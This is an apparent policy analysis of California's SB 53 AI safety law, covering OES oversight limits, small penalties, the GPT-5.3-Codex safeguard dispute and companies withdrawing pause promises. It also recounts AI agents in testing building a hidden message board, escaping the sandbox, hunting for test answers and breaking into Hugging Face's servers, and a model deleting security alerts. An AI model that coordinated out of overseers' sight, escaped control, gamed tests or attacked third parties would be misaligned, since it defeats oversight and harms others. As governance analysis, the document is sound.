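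Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clarity about who makes decisions. The timing suggests that the laws made the documents more complete. There is much less evidence that the laws led to new safeguards, although a company could have added some without announcing them.

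### What OES can see, share and check

OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. For the summaries of internal-use risks, the law requires OES only to set up a way to receive them, keep them secure, and restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". It does not require anyone to read the summaries, though someone presumably does.

OES also has little power to check what it reads. Suppose Halden states in its summary that an unreleased model is unlikely to escape the company's control. SB 53 doesn't let OES demand the full assessment, interview the staff who did it or test the model. If OES suspects the summary is false, its best option is probably to alert the attorney general, who can sue. But a summary can leave out a great deal without being false. The right to redact applies to documents a company publishes, and a developer hardly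 needs it for a summary because it chooses what to include.

The rules on sharing are stricter for internal-use summaries than for incident reports. OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering any danger to trade secrets or security. That permission doesn't cover internal-use summaries, so federal testers at CAISI, who have much more experience with frontier models than a state emergency agency, may never see them.

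The public sees even less. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from public records requests. When a company redacts part of a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, which gives readers some sense of how much is missing.

On August 10, 2026, a state Assembly committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, testified that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, then said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

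Her remark suggests that the law reveals little to people outside OES. It is not evidence that companies were breaking the law. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that analyzed the bill, and seven months after it took effect she could not tell whether it was working. She could read the published frameworks, but she would have needed information that the law keeps confidential to know whether developers followed them or had sent OES their summaries. OES might have been able to help by announcing how many developers had submitted a summary, since a count would reveal nothing about the contents.

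### The reports due from January 2027

Starting January 1, 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly report on critical safety incidents. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblower disclosures. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Those recommendations may matter more in the long run if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

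The first OES report may contain very little. The best-known AI security incident of 2026 did not qualify for it, and the report does not have to mention the internal-use summaries. OES will also have to be vague about any incidents it includes, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account would point to one of them. If the total is zero or near zero, readers will not be able to tell whether serious incidents were rare, the definition excluded them, or companies failed to report them, so officials should be careful not to present a low number as good news.

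This is a problem for what may be the best defense of the law, that its main product is evidence. Soon after Newsom signed it, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". The think tank that published their commentary, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the idea in November 2026 in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long guide to implementing the law by thirteen writers led by Singer.

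According to the guide, lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing information about AI risks that lawmakers can use in later policies. Companies supply the evidence, and government bodies verify it. On this view, it would be a mistake to judge the law mainly by whether it has already made anyone safer.

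The argument is reasonable and fits how little the law demands. It also implies that the law should be judged by whether useful evidence reaches people who can act on it, and by that standard the record so far is mixed. The public has several new documents that mostly restate old practices. OES may have a full year of summaries about internal deployment, which would be valuable, but legislators have no clear right to them. The state can punish false claims under the statute but has very few ways to discover them.

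Ziosi and the other writers seem aware of these limits. They write that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be, which largely determines whether SB 53 produces evidence or compliance theatre. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined OES, which suggests that the agency is acquiring some expertise. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, has moved to Anthropic, and one of the guide's advisers is now at OpenAI.

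### Eight minutes of revenue

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of that year, or about $128,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals just under eight minutes of that revenue.

If Anthropic kept up that pace for a full year, its revenue would be $68 billion, and the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be about $2 billion. That is eleven days of revenue and roughly 2,000 times the Californian maximum. (An actual EU fine would depend on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a company growing this fast could be far lower.)

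Cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million made less difference than it might seem, at least for the biggest developers. Anthropic would have earned back the original amount in 78 minutes. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the current maximum is still only about seventeen and a half hours of revenue.

A better comparison for the penalty is the cost of obeying the law. Suppose that another week of safety testing would cost a company of Anthropic's size 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the testing and pay the $1 million penalty. The penalty could exceed the cost of testing if the attorney general proved many violations, but the law doesn't explain how to count them, and even fifty would cost Anthropic only six and a half hours of revenue. The trade associations called $1 million "excessive"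 for a paperwork error, but they were lobbying for a weaker bill at the time, so their complaint is weak evidence that the amount would change anyone's behavior.

If the law deters large developers, it probably does so in other ways. A lawsuit could force a company to hand over internal messages about its safety decisions, some of which might become public. Investors could sue a company whose statements about its safeguards turned out to be false. Customers such as banks and hospitals may not want to buy from a developer that a state has accused of lying about catastrophic risk. All of these deterrents require somebody to find the violation first, and detecting violations is the weakest part of the law.

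Developers also have reason to fear a stricter law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for signs that the models might break into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

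On November 18 Newsom released recommendations that go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before and after release, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to enact them.

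## The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without some of the safeguards that the framework attaches to that rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation on February 10, along with OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

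The missing safeguards were meant to protect against the model itself rather than against malicious customers. A model that is good at hacking could in principle break out of the closed environment it runs in, disable the software that monitors it, or sabotage the company's research. OpenAI calls protections against such actions "safeguards against misalignment". One example is a monitor that blocks a harmful action before the model completes it.

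### What OpenAI had promised

The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has one column for the risk at each level of ability and another for the safeguards. In the safeguards column for a High cybersecurity rating, OpenAI promised to require misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" and attached no other condition.

The risk column describes the danger that outsiders will carry out more cyberattacks and the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI wrote that the second danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a full cyberattack.

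OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, applied the same phrase to the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models with both a High cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading it did not have to add extra safeguards.

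This reading has some basis. The misalignment safeguards exist because of the danger to OpenAI's own controls, and OpenAI had described that danger as depending on autonomy. Some doubt about the wording also arose long before the dispute. In April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of a High cybersecurity rating but added "probably", and said it was unclear whether autonomy was the crucial trigger. AI Lab Watch was very critical of OpenAI, so it had no motive to invent an excuse for the company.

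The literal reading still seems stronger. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI proposed a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. If the cybersecurity clause also depended on autonomy, it would add almost nothing to that proposal.

The framework's appendix is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five kinds of argument that a company could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, including that the model lacks autonomy. As evidence for this, OpenAI suggested tests showing that the model cannot act alone. A lack of autonomy was therefore a way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have had to demonstrate it. On OpenAI's later reading, it did not have to meet the requirement at all unless there was evidence that the model was autonomous.

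If the literal reading is correct, OpenAI probably broke its promise. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed the models' actions after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. It could have made one of the other arguments in the appendix, such as the strength of its sandboxes, but it published none.

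### Whether the model could work alone

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to apply the safeguards if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI's proxy in the safety report was Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding* that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent on it, up from 64 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI admitted that it had neither a robust test for long-range autonomy nor a robust threshold, so it is hard to know what score would have counted against the model.

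Other results in the safety report are mixed. In simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts. The testers had told it to attack the network, so this is evidence of skill rather than disobedience. The federal testers at CAISI saw that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

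GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security lab Irregular gave it. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding, and the model may well have fallen short of it.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex deserved a High cybersecurity rating, and gave it one anyway because it could not rule out that level of ability. But when it lacked good evidence about the model's autonomy, it treated that as a reason to do less. Mowshowitz argues that a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability should assume the model has it, and that OpenAI should have applied this rule to autonomy too.

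Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models it had tested, although the model rarely deceived anyone covertly. Apollo warned that this improvement might weaken, in the safety report's words, "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's defense was such an argument.

### Who interprets an unclear clause

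Before a release, OpenAI itself decides what its Preparedness Framework means. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and may act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework gives outsiders no say in what it means. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute over the framework's meaning before a model ships.

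A court could decide the dispute after a release, but only if the attorney general sues. It isn't obvious how a court would read the clause. In contract cases, judges often interpret an unclear term against whoever wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But a safety framework is not a contract, and judges are usually reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule.

OpenAI might also claim that it had read its own framework in good faith. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements that were also reasonable, so it could protect the spokesperson's claim that OpenAI had complied with the law. On its face, the exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. Good faith might reduce the penalty, which depends partly on how serious the violation was.

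The timing makes it harder to call OpenAI's conduct reasonable. In its November 2025 safety report for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It had about three months to check what the framework would require when that happened, and SB 53 would have let it rewrite the clause before the release. Instead, OpenAI explained what it had meant by the clause in a note near the end of a long safety report and promised clearer wording later. This could easily have been carelessness. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies.

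Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made the same point more sharply. He said the clause did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

### The attorney general's response

The coverage of the dispute mentions no action by California's attorney general over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project made its accusation publicly, and Nolan's article doesn't mention a formal filing with the state.

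The dispute came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, revisited the February accusation and reported no enforcement action. The lack of a reported action does not clear OpenAI, because the attorney general could have been investigating without announcing it.

The models in the July breach reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's condition appeared to be met. That is a fair question about July, but the breach is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, because the July models were newer and more capable.

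In July there was also a dispute about another clause, in which OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity until it had specified suitable safeguards. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached it, but conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether they had.

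### What a published promise made possible

The February dispute is decent evidence for the law's defenders. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, compared two public documents and found a mismatch, and within five days of the release OpenAI had to defend itself in the press. OpenAI published both kinds of document before SB 53, so the nonprofit could have made the comparison without the law. But the law put more pressure on OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that it is much easier to explain to people that a company appears to have broken the law than that it has departed from its own policy. OpenAI's reply also carried some legal risk, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance.

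There is less evidence that the dispute made anyone safer. OpenAI had written its explanation before the Midas Project accused it, and on February 9 it was extending the model to more coding tools. OpenAI wrote in the safety report that it was accelerating its work on monitoring and on tests for autonomy, but it attributed this to the growing abilities of its models. The attorney general could read the same two documents as everyone else, while the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning stayed inside the company.

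### Vague promises are safer to make

The dispute arose because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise and then admitted that its monitoring fell short of the standard. A developer that had not promised misalignment safeguards could have released the same model without breaking its framework. Mowshowitz, who believes that OpenAI did break the law, complains that SB 53 in effect punishes the company for making good commitments and for being honest about missing them.

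OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, gives the company more discretion over safeguards than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework was presumably the binding document in February, when it was the only framework OpenAI had published. The new framework now fills that role in California. Its second tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, but no clause ties that tier to misalignment safeguards. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" instead. The Midas Project would have had a much weaker case if OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June.

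The February dispute may not have caused this change. OpenAI wrote the new document to satisfy European rules as well, and a general document naturally leaves out details. Still, the incentive to leave them out is clear, and other companies face it too. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework for defining tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

Exact numbers don't completely solve the problem either, because a developer can still decide which models they cover. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a model a week later that lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

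### Could a regulator require precision?

A legislature could give a regulator the power to reject unclear clauses in safety frameworks. For example, Halden might have to write that any model rated High for hacking needs real-time monitoring before more than 50 employees use it, unless the model fails a named test of whether it can work alone for a day. Halden would still choose the numbers, but an outsider could check whether it had kept the promise, and Halden could not claim on the day of a release that the clause had another condition.

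SB 53 gives no agency this power. Gallagher reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that officials probably shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think companies should write their own. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for meeting them.

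Ball's objection is much weaker against a rule that requires a company with no adequate test for a condition to assume the riskier answer. Officials could enforce this rule without knowing how much autonomy is dangerous, and OpenAI would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of its clause. However, a company could avoid the rule by deleting the promise of safeguards from its framework, so the rule would work only if the law also required frameworks to include certain safeguards.

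## Companies that withdrew promises to pause development

A developer can avoid state enforcement of a promise by deleting it from its safety framework. The most demanding promise in any framework is to stop developing a model until its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic withdrew its version of that promise on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. By July, a panel of reviewers had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs. The dates and stated reasons for these changes fit other explanations better than the idea that binding rules led the companies to promise less.

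### Anthropic's old and new wording

When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Anthropic later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

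Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect, the second version widened the exception a great deal. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections, though it said it would then press the US government to act.

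Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the company's old requirements into measures it will take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, for example, used to be a requirement for sufficiently capable models and is now a recommendation. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

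Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, and both depend on its competitors. They involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

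### What Anthropic added

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes a single new model, a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from all the company's public models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model qualifies, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of it.

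Anthropic's Risk Reports could improve what outsiders can see. Williams and Freund observe that the reports' contents look broadly consistent with what developers must send California in quarterly summaries. Those summaries are confidential and go only to OES, but Anthropic has volunteered to publish roughly the same information, with some redactions.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any report in which the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to start outside reviews before they were required, and METR has since published one.

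The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of Anthropic's goals. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft. Another is to develop a way to attack its own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic (2026) described these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it will grade its own progress. The policy is also easy to revise, and Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May.

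### Four retreats in one index

The claim that four companies retreated comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, using a fixed standard rather than ranking the companies against one another. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32.

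| Company | Framework graded | Change in the promise to pause, according to the reviewers | Grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Replaced a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one that depends on competitors | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors | C+ |
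| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Effectively voided the promises in earlier versions | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Backslid on earlier promises | C- |

Of the four changes, OpenAI's looks the mildest, because it kept its promise to halt development at the "Critical" level of ability. OpenAI may relax other safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without them, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

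Google DeepMind now releases a model only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. The reviewers could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta's framework gives the board a general oversight role but no specified power over these decisions.

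Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their views probably affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents. The grades are also a poor measure of whether a company kept its promise to pause. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the edition that criticized its retreat, and Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework.

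The companies still talk about pauses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also expressed support. But they would stop only if other well-resourced developers, including those in China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

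### Competition and politics

Competition is the reason the companies give most often. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. OpenAI's relaxed clause refers directly to other developers' actions.

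Companies have some reason to emphasize this explanation, because it lets them blame their rivals, but it still fits the evidence well. The promises that Anthropic kept or added are those that would not set it back much in a race, or that apply when it is ahead.

Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had originally planned to install safeguards once its models reached a dangerous threshold, then use the evidence to persuade governments to require the same of all developers. The US government instead came to favor competitiveness and growth. The evidence was also less persuasive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Politics and competition are hard to separate, because a law that made all developers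 pause would have removed the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

Both pressures existed before February 2026, so they don't fully explain the timing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had pushed for it since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the revision's main purpose was to fix flaws in the policy's design. Under the old version, announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls.

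Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. A promise to pause barely constrains a company while the dangerous model is far away, but by early 2026 that model was no longer far away. This seems to be the best explanation for the timing of the withdrawal.

Karnofsky's account also gives legislators a reason for caution about making such promises binding. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous duty, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it will be tempted to say it hasn't. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem when it had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. A legally enforceable pause would make the temptation stronger unless someone outside the company evaluated the model.

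### Fear of liability

Liability arguably leads companies to promise less. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its promises but not for making modest ones, so a careful lawyer would advise it to remove any promise it might not keep. A promise to stop work on its most valuable product would be among the first removed.

There is no direct evidence that companies withdrew their promises to avoid legal liability. Anthropic's announcement, its new policy and Karnofsky's long post all discuss reasons for the change, and none gives legal liability as one. No company, former employee or company lawyer seems to have publicly connected any of the four retreats to SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Liability may still have played a part, because legal advice is usually confidential and few companies would want to announce that they had cut a safety promise to avoid being sued over it.

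The timing is evidence against liability as the original cause. Karnofsky began his campaign seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI published its relaxed clause more than five months before the signing. Both may have had European rules or a future American law in mind, but California could not yet enforce companies' promises when they acted.

Anthropic also had an easier way to protect itself, because two months before the revision it had put its legal commitments in a separate compliance framework. If that separation holds up in court, California could not have fined Anthropic for breaking its promise to pause, so the company gained little legal protection by deleting the promise. If its lawyers doubted the separation, they had a motive to trim the voluntary policy as well. They do seem to have compared that policy with the statute, since Anthropic explains in a footnote that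 it uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense from SB 53 and deals with the legal definition elsewhere.

The small penalty is another problem for the theory. Pausing development for months would cost a leading company far more than $1 million, so the fine alone gives it little reason to delete the promise. Avoiding the embarrassment of a public accusation, like the one OpenAI had faced two weeks earlier, is a better reason.

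Liability is a more plausible explanation for Meta. It published its new framework in April 2026, after SB 53 took effect, and the document makes an executive responsible for "internal use reports", which sound like the summaries that California requires. Meta thus appears to have written its main safety policy with the law in mind, whereas Anthropic kept the two separate. Google DeepMind also revised its framework that month. Both companies acted about seven weeks after Anthropic, and Williams and Freund had worried in advance that others would treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse. Because the April revisions came after both SB 53 and Anthropic's change, their timing doesn't show whether the companies were being legally cautious or imitating Anthropic.

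### No minimum in the law

SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to make the same change in its binding framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic voluntarily published the new policy and its reasons sooner, on the day the policy took effect, because its own policy already called for prompt publication.

SB 53 requires an explanation but sets no minimum, so no threshold has to trigger a pause. The EU Code of Practice comes closer to requiring one. Its signatories agree to decide whether to continue developing, releasing and using a model based on whether its risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. But each company defines acceptable risk for itself, and Meta has not signed.

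A stricter law might not have passed. Scott Wiener, whose tougher bill Governor Newsom had vetoed, defended SB 53 in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

Withdrawing these promises could also make a future legal minimum harder to enact. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. If the leading companies no longer promise to pause, legislators lose an industry practice they could have copied. Karnofsky thinks the revision might instead persuade them that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. So far, most of the people who have drawn that conclusion from the revision already believed it.

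### Modest promises that companies keep

Defenders of the revision argue that a modest promise can protect people better than an ambitious one. Suppose Halden promises to stop all development unless it can protect its model weights from foreign spies. It later finds that it can't, and drops the promise. If it had instead promised to move the weights by March to machines that only ten employees can access, it might have kept that promise.

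Williams and Freund were unhappy with Anthropic's revision at first but came to accept most of this argument. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would abandon under pressure.

Anthropic's history gives the argument some support. Karnofsky credits the old policy with driving the company to build strong filters against misuse for biological and chemical weapons, which was difficult but achievable. The company felt much less urgency about the next level of safeguards because it was so far out of reach. He compares this to a runner who gets a better time when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record.

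However, Anthropic built those filters while the promise to pause was still in force. Karnofsky believes the work got done mainly because everyone at the company knew it was a public goal, but he cannot rule out that the threat of having to delay a model also helped. Williams and Freund add that the old promise meant releasing an unsafe model would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to the world, and would have attracted much more attention than a report that admits a high risk and then defends the release.

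The revision also led some people to trust Anthropic less. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some close observers now consider safety commitments from any AI developer worthless.

The most informative test will come when Anthropic has a model that crosses one of the higher thresholds before the recommended safeguards are ready. If the Risk Report leads the board to delay or restrict that model, the new policy will have achieved much of what the old one promised. If the report concludes that the danger is high and the release goes ahead on schedule, the critics will have been right about what was lost. (OpenAI twice paused some of its own training in 2026, so a developer can stop for a short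 time without losing its place.)

Anthropic's Roadmap should provide evidence sooner, because it sets dated public goals and outsiders can count how many the company meets and how many it quietly makes easier. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind and Meta will publish anything as informative as Anthropic's Risk Reports. A company that drops an ambitious promise can't use this defense unless it makes a modest but useful one instead.

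## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's OES concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The law already required OpenAI to follow its safety framework, and the company spent the four months after the breach rebuilding its safeguards. The breach is therefore evidence about both preparedness and what regulators can see.

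### Ten weeks of warning signs

The first signs appeared in training, two months before the breach. On May 12 an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, could not reach a file it needed. It left a note on an internal server that supplies software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found the server and left notes too, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had not set these agents up to communicate. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

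| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden access and messages |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | The overloaded server fails; OpenAI closes the gaps it knows about and restarts its hacking tests |
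| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

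OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the breach. The responders in June understood that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant the messages were, and their repairs wiped the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI conceded in its summary of the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

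### The attack

The test behind the breach, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The models got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, which had its own internet connection. They then searched for the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

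The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. Agents using the two models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's records contain 17,613 actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the company's corrected durations as about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half days inside its systems.

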